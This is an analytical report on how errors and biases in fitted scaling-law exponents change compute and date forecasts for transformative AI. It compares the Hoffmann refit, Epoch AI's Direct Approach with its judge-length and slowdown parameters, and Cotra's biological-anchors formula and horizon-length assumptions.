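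How strongly the fitted parameters are correlated depends on the formula and the data. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) refit a different scaling law to 1,500 bootstrap samples and plotted the parameters in pairs. The lower-order coefficients for model size and data were only weakly correlated. The coefficient that gives the curve its bend was almost uncorrelated with the other parameters, because none of them could produce that bend. Parameters are correlated when a change in one can offset a change in another, as with E and the exponents in the Hoffmann law.

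The delta method fails altogether when the uncertainty is very large, because a tangent at a single best estimate can't describe such a wide range. *Practical Scaling Laws* fitted its own eight-parameter law to the runs of Porian and colleagues, and 95 percent of the bootstrap values for the exponent on parameter count fell between 0.108 and 0.326. Cutting the parameter term tenfold takes about 3 orders of magnitude more parameters if the exponent is 0.326, and more than 9 if it is 0.108. The range for E was zero to 2.17 nats.

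### Why the upper tail is longer

Compute depends on 1/α and 1/β, so overestimating an exponent causes a larger error in required compute than underestimating it by the same amount. With Epoch AI's values, the central estimate is that a tenfold cut in reducible loss takes 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute. If the estimates of both exponents are two standard deviations too high, the true requirement is 9.7 orders of magnitude, which is 3.2 above the central estimate. If both are two standard deviations too low, it is 4.9, which is only 1.6 below. With the refit's smaller standard deviations, the gaps are nearly equal, at 0.7 above and 0.6 below.

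This skew hardly affects the median. The lower half of the possible values of α produces the upper half of the values of 1/α, so the median of 1/α is one over the median of α. Adding 1/β, which is also skewed, moves the median by less than 0.1 orders of magnitude per tenfold cut, even with Epoch AI's wide errors.

The mean of C behaves very differently because a few enormous values dominate it. If log₁₀ C is normally distributed, the ratio of the mean to the median depends only on the standard error of log₁₀ C. This assumption ignores the skew just described, so it understates the problem.

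| Case, for a target of 0.01 nats | Standard error of log₁₀ C | Mean of C divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| Refit errors, curve turned at the pivot | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI's errors, curve turned at the pivot | 1.5 | About 400 |
| Epoch AI's errors, parameters drawn separately | 3.7 | About 10¹⁶ |

If an exponent follows a normal distribution, the mean of required compute, C, is infinite because the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. A simulation will still give a finite average, but that average will depend mostly on the largest draw and vary between runs. The median and percentiles of C don't have this problem. The mean of log C is also usable if the errors are small, and it suits a forecast of dates better than the mean of C because, when compute grows exponentially at a steady rate, each order of magnitude takes the same number of years.

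### A wider forecast or a different one

Random error in the exponents widens a forecast, which raises the probability of both low and high compute requirements. If the median requirement is 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP and the standard error is 0.42 orders of magnitude, the chance that 10²⁹ FLOP would be enough is about one in 4,000. With a standard error of 1.5 orders of magnitude, it is about one in six. Greater uncertainty about the exponent is therefore a reason to take an early date more seriously, even though the forecast's long tail is toward high compute requirements.

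A bias in the exponent shifts the median compute forecast. Correcting the faulty optimisation in the Hoffmann study, for example, lowered the compute increase needed for a tenfold cut in reducible loss from 6.46 to 5.61 orders of magnitude, a change almost four times the refit's standard error. The compute required to reach the target of 0.01 nats fell by a factor of about 100, and putting the five outliers back into the refit would lower it by a further factor of 14. When they published the refit, Besiroglu and colleagues noted that many results built on the original values might need revising, including some of Epoch's own.

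Changing the formula can change the compute estimate even more. On the Farseer runs, the compute exponents under the Hoffmann and Skaling formulas imply that a tenfold cut takes 7.9 and 13.9 orders of magnitude more compute, respectively. On Meta's own grid, the figures are 6.2 and 9.5. The gaps between formulas are many times larger than the 0.22 that comes from random error in the refit. More runs would shrink the random error but would not remove the bias from a wrong formula.

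## What happens to the Direct Approach forecast when the exponents change?

Barnett and Besiroglu's Direct Approach extrapolates loss to the point where a judge would find it very hard to tell a model's text from a human's. Replacing Hoffmann's original exponents with the corrected ones lowers the estimated compute needed to reach that point by a little over two orders of magnitude. In one rerun of the forecast, this change also moved the median date ten years earlier. But the result is even more sensitive to how much text the judge must read and how much of the evidence in it the judge misses, and nobody has measured either well.

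### How loss becomes a length of text

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a skilled human's, the model must be able to do the work, because any weakness would give it away. But a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a human. For example, a program can play Go very well in a style no human would use. The compute needed to imitate people is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed to match them, though a soft one, because it also depends on the scaling law and on rough guesses about judges.

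The Direct Approach measures imitation by k-performance, which is how much of a model's output a judge must see, on average, before reliably telling it from a human expert's. Suppose a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves to tell a chess program from a human grandmaster. Most games end sooner, so the program probably plays at least about as well as a grandmaster.

For text, k-performance follows from the loss. If the loss floor E is the entropy of human text, the reducible loss R is the divergence between human text and the model's predictions. This equals the average evidence, in nats per token, that a human text gives against having come from the model. An ideal judge knows each token's probability under both human and model authorship, starts at even odds, updates them after each token, and stops when 90 percent confident of either answer. At that point the odds are nine to one, which is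 ln 9, or 2.20 nats, from even odds. The judge will be wrong one time in ten, so the average net evidence at the stopping point is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76 nats. An ideal judge therefore needs about 1.76/R tokens.

Human judges need more. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person updates in the same direction as the ideal judge but more slowly, by a constant slowdown factor s. A person who notices only one clue in s would need the same amount of text on average. This gives

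k = 1.76 s/R

Under the refitted Hoffmann law, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.16 nats, so an ideal judge would need 11 tokens to identify its text. A judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 600 tokens.

The derivation treats language as stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that its statistics don't drift as a text goes on and that one very long text is representative of all texts. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that real language is not like this. The derivation also relates loss, which measures evidence on human text, to k-performance, which concerns text written by the model. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, derives nearly the same formula and assumes that evidence accumulates at about the same rate on both kinds of text once the model is close to human.

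The last step is to find the compute at which the scaling law reaches the required R. Because k is inversely proportional to R, fooling the judge for ten times as long takes a tenfold cut in reducible loss. That cut requires 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute with the original exponents and 5.6 with the corrected ones.

Epoch AI chose k with scientific papers in mind, because it considers automating science a strong candidate for a transformative change. It estimates that the average paper is about 5,600 tokens long. An internal poll gave an 80 percent interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for k, with a median of about 21,000, or nearly four papers. The poll's median for the slowdown was 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290.

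### A worked example

If k is 21,000 tokens and the slowdown is 53, the reducible loss has to fall to 1.76 × 53/21,000, or about 0.0044 nats, which is 1/35 of Chinchilla's. The table shows what it takes to reach that loss under three fits of the Hoffmann runs. The figures were calculated for this report from the published parameters and do not appear in the studies.

| Fit | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
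|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, unrounded | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 10^34.8 |
| Refit, 240 runs | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10^32.5 |
| Refit with the five outliers | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 10^31.1 |

The correction by Besiroglu and colleagues lowers the compute requirement by a factor of about 200, mainly by reducing the number of training tokens. Restoring the five outliers lowers it by another factor of about 20.

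Small inaccuracies in the parameters also affect the forecast. Rounding the original exponents to 0.34 and 0.28 raises the first requirement to 10^35.1. Epoch AI lists the coefficient A as 306 in the description of its interactive model, but Hoffmann and colleagues reported 406. This is probably a typo, but if the model also used 306, its compute requirement would be too low by a factor of 2.3.

### Fixed exponents and separate draws

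The original February 2023 forecast held the scaling law fixed and varied only k and the slowdown. Barnett and Besiroglu judged that k was probably more uncertain than the law. The interactive model later drew A, B, α and β separately, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each exponent, which widens the forecast artificially.

The delta method roughly estimates how much each source of uncertainty contributes at the target of 0.0044 nats. These figures are also this report's own calculations and use the original exponents except in the third row.

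| Source of uncertainty | Standard deviation of required compute (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|
| Length of text, k | 5.2 |
| Slowdown factor | 4.6 |
| Exponents, with the refit's standard errors and the curve held at the middle of the runs | 0.5 |
| Exponents, with Epoch AI's errors and the curve held at the middle of the runs | 1.7 |
| Exponents, with Epoch AI's errors and all four parameters drawn separately | 4.0 |

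Drawing the exponents separately more than doubles their contribution to the forecast's uncertainty, but widens the whole forecast only from 7.1 to 7.9 orders of magnitude, because k and the slowdown alone account for 6.9. Barnett and Besiroglu were therefore right that k matters more than the random error in the exponents.

The values of the exponents still affect the width of the forecast, because 1/γ multiplies any uncertainty about k or the slowdown. Switching to the refit lowers the combined effect of these two uncertainties from 6.9 to 6.0 orders of magnitude, which is a larger change than the widening caused by the remaining random error in the exponents.

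Drawing the parameters separately would still be unsafe if the refit's standard deviations replaced Epoch AI's. In the refit with outliers, the standard error of B is so large that two in five draws from a normal distribution would be negative, implying that more data makes the model worse.

### Adjusting for past training runs and for the upper bound

A distribution this wide puts some probability on compute levels developers have already reached. With only k and the slowdown varying, about 8 percent of the probability lies below 10²⁵ FLOP under the original exponents, 11 percent under the refit and 13 percent under the refit with outliers. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, the LessWrong version of Barnett's post on the method, noticed that the first version of the forecast gave a 12 percent chance that transformative AI already existed. Barnett replied that this was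 not so bad for a model built without reference to what had happened. Later versions correct for it.

Epoch AI adjusts its forecast for the absence of transformative AI so far by treating its arrival as a random event whose yearly rate rises with compute. If the requirement is T and the largest training run uses compute C, the rate is (C/T)^0.3 per year. The model then accounts for eight years without transformative AI at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵, roughly the largest training run at the time. By this formula, a requirement of 10²⁵ FLOP keeps about a fifth of its original probability, one of 10²⁷ about two-thirds and one of 10³⁰ about 95 percent, before the total is scaled back to one. Deleting everything below 10²⁵ FLOP would instead rule out a requirement just under that line and leave one just above it untouched, although the failure of a run at 10²⁵ FLOP to produce transformative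 AI is evidence against both.

The update raises the median requirement, and it does so slightly more for the corrected fits because they had more probability at low compute. In the worked example, the three medians become about 10^35.8, 10^33.7 and 10^32.5 FLOP. The gap between the original fit and the refit narrows only from 2.3 to 2.1 orders of magnitude.

Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI made a second adjustment in July 2023. It moved every requirement closer to 10²⁵ FLOP by multiplying the distance, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. A requirement of 10^34.8 becomes 10^32.0, a larger reduction than correcting the exponents gave. The rescaling also shrinks the gap between the two fits from 2.3 to 1.7 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI chose the fraction by judgement, not from the scaling law. It thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high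 if developers kept to the same kind of model. Whether the bound is looser than that depends partly on what the AI systems of 2026 can already do.

### The rerun by Convergence Analysis

Convergence Analysis, a group that studies scenarios for the future of AI, tested the corrected exponents in May 2024. Users could not change the scaling law in the interactive model, so the group copied the code notebook behind the original forecast and ran it with all three sets of parameters.

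| | Hoffmann's parameters | Refit, 240 runs | Refit with the five outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median compute requirement (FLOP) | 10³⁶ | 10³⁴ | 10³³ |
| Median year | 2054 | 2044 | 2040 |
| Probability by 2030 | 10% | 19% | 24% |
| Probability by 2050 | 43% | 62% | 69% |
| Probability by 2100 | 83% | 89% | 91% |

The median requirements agree with the worked example after the update on past runs, allowing for rounding to whole orders of magnitude. The correction nearly doubles the probability of transformative AI by 2030 but adds only six percentage points by 2100. Convergence Analysis found this worrying, because people who relied on the published Hoffmann law might be expecting transformative AI too late.

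The table does not isolate the effect of the exponents. Convergence Analysis lists standard errors of 0.05 for both original exponents, 0.02 for α and 0.05 for β in the refit, and 0.04 for α and 0.02 for β in the refit with outliers. Some of these differ from the published values, and if the notebook used them, the uncertainty in the exponents changed along with their central values. The notebook's results also differ from those of the interactive model, which at the time gave a median of 2033 with Hoffmann's parameters, 21 years earlier than the notebook's median with the same scaling law. This gap is twice the effect of the correction. The group suspected that the two versions used different values for k and the slowdown and generated the compute distribution differently. It presented its results as a rough indication of direction, not as a new forecast.

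Inputs unrelated to the scaling law have also moved the date. The interactive model's median was 2036 when Epoch AI released it in May 2023, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, and Epoch AI's page now gives 2029. The page lists several changes, including new growth rates for spending and algorithmic efficiency and a fix for a bug that produced extremely low requirements, but it lists no change to the exponents.

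The XPT post also ran the model with inputs from participants in a forecasting tournament on existential risk. Superforecasters' inputs gave a 53 percent probability of transformative AI by 2070, but superforecasters who were asked directly put it at 3.75 percent. Experts' inputs gave 65 percent, and experts who were asked directly said 16 percent. Forecasters can evidently accept many of the model's inputs and still reject its conclusion.

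### Why k and the slowdown matter more

Convergence Analysis also varied k and the slowdown in the interactive model. The table lists those results alongside the changes in exponents. The middle column shows new calculations that omit the update and the 5/7 rescaling, and its last three rows use the original exponents.

| Change | Shift in median requirement (orders of magnitude) | Median year |
|---|---|---|
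| Original exponents to refit | −2.3 | 2054 to 2044 (notebook) |
| Refit to refit with outliers | −1.3 | 2044 to 2040 (notebook) |
| k ten times larger | +6.5 | 2033 to 2057 (interactive model) |
| Slowdown range from 6.6–433 to 5–100 | +2.4 | 2033 to 2039 (interactive model) |
| Slowdown range from 6.6–433 to 2–5 | +7.9 | 2033 to 2076 (interactive model) |

A better judge raises the compute requirement, since the model has to be closer to human to go undetected over the same length of text. The update had already removed most of the low requirements, so changes that lowered the requirement had much less effect on the date, and the earliest median the group could produce was 2025.

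None of these changes to k is extreme. Raising it tenfold would require a model to pass for a scientist over nearly forty papers instead of four. Lowering it to a single average paper would reduce the requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude with the original exponents, more than the correction does.

The slowdown can in principle be measured. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time, paying them for quick and well-calibrated answers, and comparing them with the ideal judge. Liu points out that the ideal judge needs to know the exact probability that a human would write each phrase, which nobody knows. Liu suggests having volunteers tell two language models apart instead, since the probabilities are then known.

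Liu also made a rough estimate from Human or Not?, a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players saw roughly 30 to 50 tokens from their partner and guessed correctly 60 to 70 percent of the time, which Liu converts to between 0.01 and 0.03 nats of evidence per token. An ideal judge facing a model trained with GPT-4's compute would get 0.14 nats per token under the original Hoffmann law, so the slowdown is between 5 and 14. The game used several different bots and let players ask questions, so this is weak evidence, though better than a poll. A slowdown of 10 instead of 53 would raise the requirement by 4.1 orders of magnitude under the refit, more than undoing the correction.

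Liu's estimate itself depends on the scaling law. Under the refit, the ideal judge would get only about 0.08 nats per token, and the slowdown would fall to between 3 and 8. The lower exponents and the higher slowdown in the original calculation therefore partly offset each other. More generally, suppose a forecaster measures how many tokens, k₀, judges need to identify an existing model trained with compute C₀. If both models divide their compute optimally, the slowdown and the coefficients cancel, leaving

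C = C₀ (k/k₀)^(1/γ)

If the forecast starts from a measurement of how well people recognise a current model's text, the compute exponent is the only scaling-law parameter that affects it. For example, if judges needed 500 tokens to identify Chinchilla's text, reaching 21,000 tokens would take 10^34.3 FLOP with the original exponents and 10^32.9 with the refit. The difference is 1.4 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.3 when the slowdown is fixed at 53. Such a measurement would therefore reduce the error from both the slowdown and the exponents.

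Changing the exponent alone can still shift a compute estimate about twentyfold, as a calculation by Liu illustrates. Liu estimates that GPT-4's text could pass for human for about 150 words, and that a scaled-up version would need two billion times the compute to do so for a 4,000-word paper. At 2023 prices, that would cost about 200 years of world economic output, and Liu concludes that the first human-level AI will not be a scaled-up GPT. Using the refit's exponent and the same 150 words reduces the multiplier to about 100 million and the cost to about ten years of world output. That is still unaffordable at 2023 prices, but it depends much less on decades of falling costs.

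Barnett used a similar calibration informally. Barnett's blog post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* suggests judging how long a passage Chinchilla can write coherently, finding the slowdown that matches, and extrapolating at that slowdown to the length of a scientific paper. This led Barnett to a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms and a hard upper bound of about 10⁴⁰. Barnett later gave a personal distribution for 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. Its centre was lowered to about 10³² FLOP because the method gives an upper bound. That distribution is less than half as wide as the model's own, but about six times as wide as the refit's random error would justify. Replacing the original exponents with the corrected ones would move its centre by less than one standard deviation.

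### Whether loss on web text measures human-level ability

Sempere liked the method but objected that the Hoffmann law has many free parameters: four numbers, the choice of formula, and the floor E. In his post, Barnett in effect replies that the method is still better than Cotra's biological anchors, because it has fewer free parameters and experiments can test it on ordinary tasks such as chess. The law's many parameters are less worrying for a compute forecast than they sound, because hundreds of runs constrain them within the range of the data, but no comparable data constrain k or the slowdown.

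Sempere also doubted the constant slowdown. A judge who knew about the slowdown could correct for it and update faster, and real judges probably make mistakes in both directions. The stopping rule is also doubtful if a model writes almost perfectly but occasionally makes an obvious error, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. The judge would then go from uncertain to nearly certain in one step, and the average evidence per token would poorly predict how long detection takes. Sempere nevertheless expected most of these approximations to introduce little error.

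Equating E with the entropy of human text is a more serious problem. A commenter on Barnett's post argued that E is only the loss that one architecture and training method approaches on one dataset. Barnett agreed, but replied that E should equal the entropy of the text if the class of models is broad enough, though real models probably would not reach that level, partly because they can only use a limited amount of preceding text.

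Even a small gap between E and the true entropy would matter, because the target is only 0.0044 nats above the floor. If E were 0.03 nats (one standard error of the refitted E) higher than the true entropy, a judge with a slowdown of 53 would identify the text after about 3,100 tokens, however large the model was. The compute calculation does not show this problem because it subtracts E at the start.

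Independent estimates of the entropy of text are far too imprecise to show which fitted floor is right. Liu converts Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 nats per token to 0.54 bits per character, while most other estimates, from guessing games and text compression, are around 0.8. The refitted floor of 1.82 nats is about 0.58 bits per character, only slightly closer. Most of the other estimates are upper limits, and they come from different texts, so they don't show that the floor is wrong. But the gap between 0.54 and 0.8 bits per character is about 0.8 nats per token, roughly 180 times the target.

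Other commenters objected that a model could reduce its average loss on web text by getting better at text that has nothing to do with research. They added that science also requires experiments, and that new findings, by definition, go beyond existing papers. Barnett accepted much of this. The method is meant to predict when models can reason reliably over long texts, and Barnett used the Hoffmann law because no comparable law for scientific work was available. Barnett also pointed out that language models already write original poems, so learning from existing text does not limit them to repeating it.

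More recent evidence supports the doubt about average loss. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that performance on individual tasks can improve, level off or get worse with scale while overall loss follows a smooth power law. They argue that averaging loss over tokens obscures information about particular tasks, and that no simple formula describes all these patterns. Barnett had anticipated this problem when listing the method's weaknesses, and suggested that forecasters might ultimately need benchmark results instead. Correcting α and β improves the prediction of average loss, but it can't show which abilities a model has at that loss.

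## How much does the data exponent matter in forecasts based on the human brain?

In forecasts that start from a model the size of the human brain, plausible errors in the exponent linking training data to parameters change the compute requirement by about 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. This effect is smaller than in the Direct Approach, and far smaller than the effect of uncertainty about how long it takes for the model to receive feedback on the tasks it learns.

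### Cotra's formula

Cotra weighs six hypotheses about what biology implies for training compute and, as Epoch AI notes, holds back 10 percent of the probability in case all six are far too low. Two of the hypotheses start from the computation in one human upbringing or in the whole of evolution, and neither involves a scaling law. The other four use this formula:

C = F × H × K × N^q

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the amount of work a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how long the model has to act before it is possible to tell whether a small change improved it. K × N^q is the number of data points, each one horizon long. The exponent q, which Cotra writes as α, determines how fast the data requirement grows with model size. It is different from the Hoffmann law's α and β, but for compute-optimal training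 it equals their ratio, α/β, or (1−a)/a in terms of the allocation exponent a.

Cotra's central value for F is 10¹⁶, ten times the central estimate for the brain. The parameter count follows from F. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter for each input, and Cotra expects 0.1 to 10 inputs per second to be enough to match human speech and reactions. Dividing F by about 30 gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

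One worked example concerns a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game in an hour. Cotra assumes 3 billion parameters, 10¹¹ operations per subjective second and a horizon of 3,600 seconds. With K = 1,700 and q = 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion data points and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Cotra priced at $200 million. (The printed calculation has 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs, but the result matches 3 billion.)

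For the brain-sized model, Cotra divides the possible horizons into three ranges, with medians of about half a minute, nine hours and one year. The corresponding median compute requirements are 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ FLOP.

### Where the 0.8 came from

Cotra has since said that the exponent rested largely on the results of Kaplan's team. The ratio of that team's exponents for parameters and data, 0.076 to 0.095, is 0.80, which describes how fast a dataset must grow with model size to prevent overfitting. The same study's allocation exponent of 0.73 implies a q of only 0.37, which describes how fast a developer with a limited budget should increase training tokens with model size. Hoffmann's allocation exponent of about 0.5 implies a q of about 1.

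The table shows what several published lines imply for a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, counting each token as one data point. The last column is calculated from the published values.

| Line | q | Data points needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's worked example | 0.80 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 1.00 | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hoffmann law, unrounded | 1.19 | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Refit, 240 runs | 0.95 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
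| Refit with the five outliers | 0.76 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

With F and H fixed, compute changes by the same factor as data. Correcting the optimiser error in the Hoffmann fit therefore lowers the compute requirement by 1.4 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.3 in the Direct Approach, and restoring the five outliers lowers it by another 1.1. The refit's random error matters less. The standard error of 0.018 on its allocation exponent translates to about 0.07 on q. Because the brain-sized model is 5.5 orders of magnitude larger than a typical model in the Hoffmann runs, the resulting error in compute is about 0.4 orders of magnitude.

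Cotra's own model allows for much more uncertainty than that. A reader who rebuilt it as a spreadsheet gave the exponent a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The spreadsheet put the requirement for a trillion-parameter model at 10^11.2 data points, give or take 1.5 orders of magnitude. The brain-sized model is only 2.5 orders of magnitude larger, so the exponent contributes 0.5 orders of magnitude of uncertainty to its data requirement, a third as much as the trillion-parameter estimate does.

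The reader then switched to Hoffmann's results, which have an exponent of 1 and use 21 trillion tokens for a trillion parameters. The median compute requirement rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. Only 0.5 orders of magnitude came from the steeper slope, and nearly all the rest came from raising the whole line. The effect of raising the line depends on which version of Cotra's line is the starting point. The line in the worked example is already much higher than the spreadsheet's, and moving from it to 20 tokens per parameter adds only one order of magnitude. Cotra's published medians fit the spreadsheet better, because the worked example's line would put the short-horizon requirement near 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³¹.

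The standard deviation of 0.2 came from judgement rather than measurement. In a discussion of the draft, Cotra described aiming for about five orders of magnitude of uncertainty either way in required compute, on top of the uncertainty in the anchor, and then dividing those five orders between model size and scaling behaviour. Cotra acknowledged that the division was somewhat arbitrary.

### Why a better scaling law can raise the requirement

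Hoffmann's result let developers reach a given loss with less compute, but it raises the compute requirement in Cotra's framework. Cotra accepted this in 2022, reasoning that the brain fixes the model's size and that a model of that size needs more data under the new law. A reader objected that the older training method still works as well as before, so finding a better one could only bring human-level AI closer.

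Which of them is right depends on what the comparison with the brain is meant to fix. If a brain-sized model reaches human level only when its data and size are in the optimal ratio, a higher q means more data and more compute. But if human level corresponds to a particular loss, a more efficient law lowers the requirement, as it does in the Direct Approach. Cotra's formula contains no measure of performance, so it can't settle the question. The objector also doubted that the optimal ratio for neural networks is relevant to brains, since evolution was constrained by skull size and by how much a person can experience in a lifetime. This objection is stronger than any dispute about whether q is 0.8 or 1, because it leaves even the direction of the correction in doubt.

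### Exponents in reinforcement learning

Cotra's longer horizons apply to a model that learns by acting and receiving rewards, whereas Kaplan and Hoffmann studied models that predict text. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested whether similar laws hold for reinforcement learning.

Hilton and colleagues first needed a substitute for loss, because game scores do not improve smoothly. In the shooting game StarPilot, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20. They defined an agent's "intrinsic performance" as the least compute that a model of any size in the same family needs to reach the same score. They then fitted a formula with one power-law term for model size and one for the number of interactions with the game, much like the terms of the Hoffmann law. The formula fitted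 well once they left out the earliest part of training.

| Setting | Allocation exponent a | Implied q |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen (simple video games) | 0.40 to 0.65 | 1.5 to 0.5 |
| Dota 2 (a battle game, one player against one) | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| Toy task of labelling handwritten digits | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.5 to 0.25 |
| Language, as measured by Hoffmann's team | 0.50 | 1.0 |

Hilton and colleagues do not think these exponents should be taken literally. They took measurements at many points along each run instead of training a separate model for every compute budget, and some of their larger models were not trained long enough for their extra size to help. Scores in reinforcement learning also vary a lot from run to run. They think careful measurement could give an allocation exponent of about 0.5, and so a q of about 1, in every domain, but they call their results inconclusive on this.

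They also warn that Cotra's framework is particularly sensitive to this exponent because it extrapolates so far. The extrapolation is longer from their experiments than from language models. The largest Dota 2 network had on the order of 10⁸ parameters, at least six orders of magnitude fewer than the brain-sized model. Over that distance, an error of 0.2 in q would change the requirement by about 1.3 orders of magnitude. When the allocation exponent a is near 0.5, an error of only 0.05 in a is enough to produce that error in q.

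The coefficient differed more, and the team thought the differences were too large to be explained by the limitations of the experiments. Dota 2 and the simplest version of the digit task had similar exponents, but a model of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 to be compute-optimal. Earlier work on predicting images and text had found a difference of about 20 times. Part of the variation may come from measuring size in parameters, since some designs perform far more operations per parameter than others. Hilton and colleagues suggest counting operations per input instead. Cotra's conversion from brain operations to parameters has the same weakness.

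Newer work suggests that reinforcement learning can be fairly predictable. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws in StarPilot and in Craftax, a survival game. The laws accurately predicted performance, the best division of resources and the best training settings for runs with up to 100 times more compute, though forecasting a brain-sized model would require a much larger extrapolation.

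### Fifteen orders of magnitude or four

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review by a researcher at Epoch AI, plotted exponents from across the scaling literature and found that many differed greatly. In the comments, a reader took the plausible range of q to be about 0.3 to 1.6, close to the range in the reinforcement learning experiments, and estimated the effect by mental arithmetic. The reader recalled Cotra's median as 10³⁵ FLOP and split it into 10¹⁶ for operations per second, 10⁵ for the horizon and 10¹⁴ for the number of data points. An exponent of 0.3 would reduce the number of data points to around 10⁷, and 1.6 would increase it to around 10²⁴. The reader concluded that the compute requirement was uncertain by about 15 orders of magnitude.

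This calculation scales the whole logarithm of the data requirement with the exponent, which keeps the line fixed at a model with one parameter. The table compares this with fixing the line at 10¹¹ parameters, about the size of the largest language models when Cotra was writing.

| Change in q, for a model with 10¹⁴ parameters | Line fixed at one parameter | Line fixed at 10¹¹ parameters |
|---|---|---|
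| From 0.8 to 1 | 2.8 orders of magnitude | 0.6 orders of magnitude |
| From 0.3 to 1.6 | 18.2 orders of magnitude | 3.9 orders of magnitude |

The right-hand column is the better guide, because this line also has to pivot around models that people have trained. Keeping K at 1,700 while changing q gives data requirements that experiments have ruled out. If q rises to 1, every model needs 1,700 tokens per parameter, and Chinchilla would have needed 85 times as much data as DeepMind used. If q falls to 0.3, a model of Chinchilla's size needs only three million tokens, about as much text as two dozen novels.

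Fixing the line at 10¹¹ parameters slightly understates the exponent's effect, because a typical model in the Hoffmann runs had just under 10⁹. If the line is fixed there instead, raising the exponent from 0.8 to 1 adds about one order of magnitude. But Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, is direct evidence for the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter close to 10¹¹, so the true increase for text is probably between 0.6 and 1 orders of magnitude.

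The review's author called the reader's argument reasonable but did not accept the range of exponents. The author thought the probability that q is 1 was more than 50 percent, partly because this value is supported by bounds from statistical learning theory, some models of scaling laws, and Hoffmann's measurement, the most careful one at scale. The author suspected that many of the scattered values came from experiments that had not found the optimal settings, as had already happened with language. Porian and colleagues' corrections to Kaplan's method later supported this suspicion.

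The author considered the coefficient the harder problem. Even if q is exactly 1, a forecaster has to know how much the horizon lengthens training on the relevant task. If nobody has trained models on that task, there are no runs at any size from which to estimate the coefficient, and the 2,000-fold difference between Dota 2 and the digit task is 3.3 orders of magnitude. The reader agreed that the requirement was uncertain by many orders of magnitude, but had somewhat more confidence in the scaling laws.

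### Horizon length

Cotra also names the horizon as the biggest source of uncertainty, and considers anything from one subjective second to several years plausible. The argument for long horizons starts with the fact that people learn new skills from far less experience than neural networks do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. A model that could replace workers or scientists would probably have to learn as efficiently as they do, and training might have to select for that ability directly. Each data point would then be an entire episode of learning something difficult. Natural selection may have produced human learning in a similar way, over generations that lasted months or years.

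There are several ways around this. People can reward actions that they expect to help later, just as parents praise children for doing homework. A long decision can consist of short reasoning steps that a model learns separately. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's Dota 2 system played at a high level after training with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes.

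Most jobs mix short and long tasks, and Cotra shows how much the average horizon depends on the mixture. Suppose a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder to tasks ten times longer, and so on from one second up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent. These horizons differ by a factor of about 150,000, and no measurement shows which share is closer to the truth.

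Hilton and colleagues did test one part of the framework, the assumption that data requirements grow in proportion to the horizon. In their digit task, they controlled how many later rewards the training algorithm credited to each action, from 1 to 256 steps. Crediting more rewards adds noise, because most of them have nothing to do with the action. Their theory divides the total noise into a part that belongs to the task itself and a part that grows with the horizon. Since an algorithm can cancel out twice the noise by averaging over twice as many samples, the data requirement should have the form

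data = u + v × horizon

where u and v depend on the model and the target performance. The number of interactions needed to reach 99 percent accuracy followed this line closely, though less so for short horizons and larger models. Lengthening the horizon therefore costs little until the second term outgrows the first, and after that the requirement grows in proportion, as Cotra assumed, without changing q. It is unclear whether the first term ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks. The digit task also left out two things that make long tasks hard, since every answer received an immediate reward and the agent never had to explore.

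*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* raises a more practical problem. The feedback loop in running a company can be up to eight orders of magnitude longer than in balancing a pole by hand, but a developer wouldn't train a model from scratch to run a company. The developer could train it mostly on short tasks, such as predicting text, and then give it a small amount of practice on long ones. Using the full horizon in the formula would then greatly overestimate the compute. The author considered estimating each phase of training separately but had not tested the idea, and called the review's conclusions weak. The author advised keeping Cotra's broad range of horizons and leaning towards the shorter ones, because developers had so far found ways to turn long problems into short ones.

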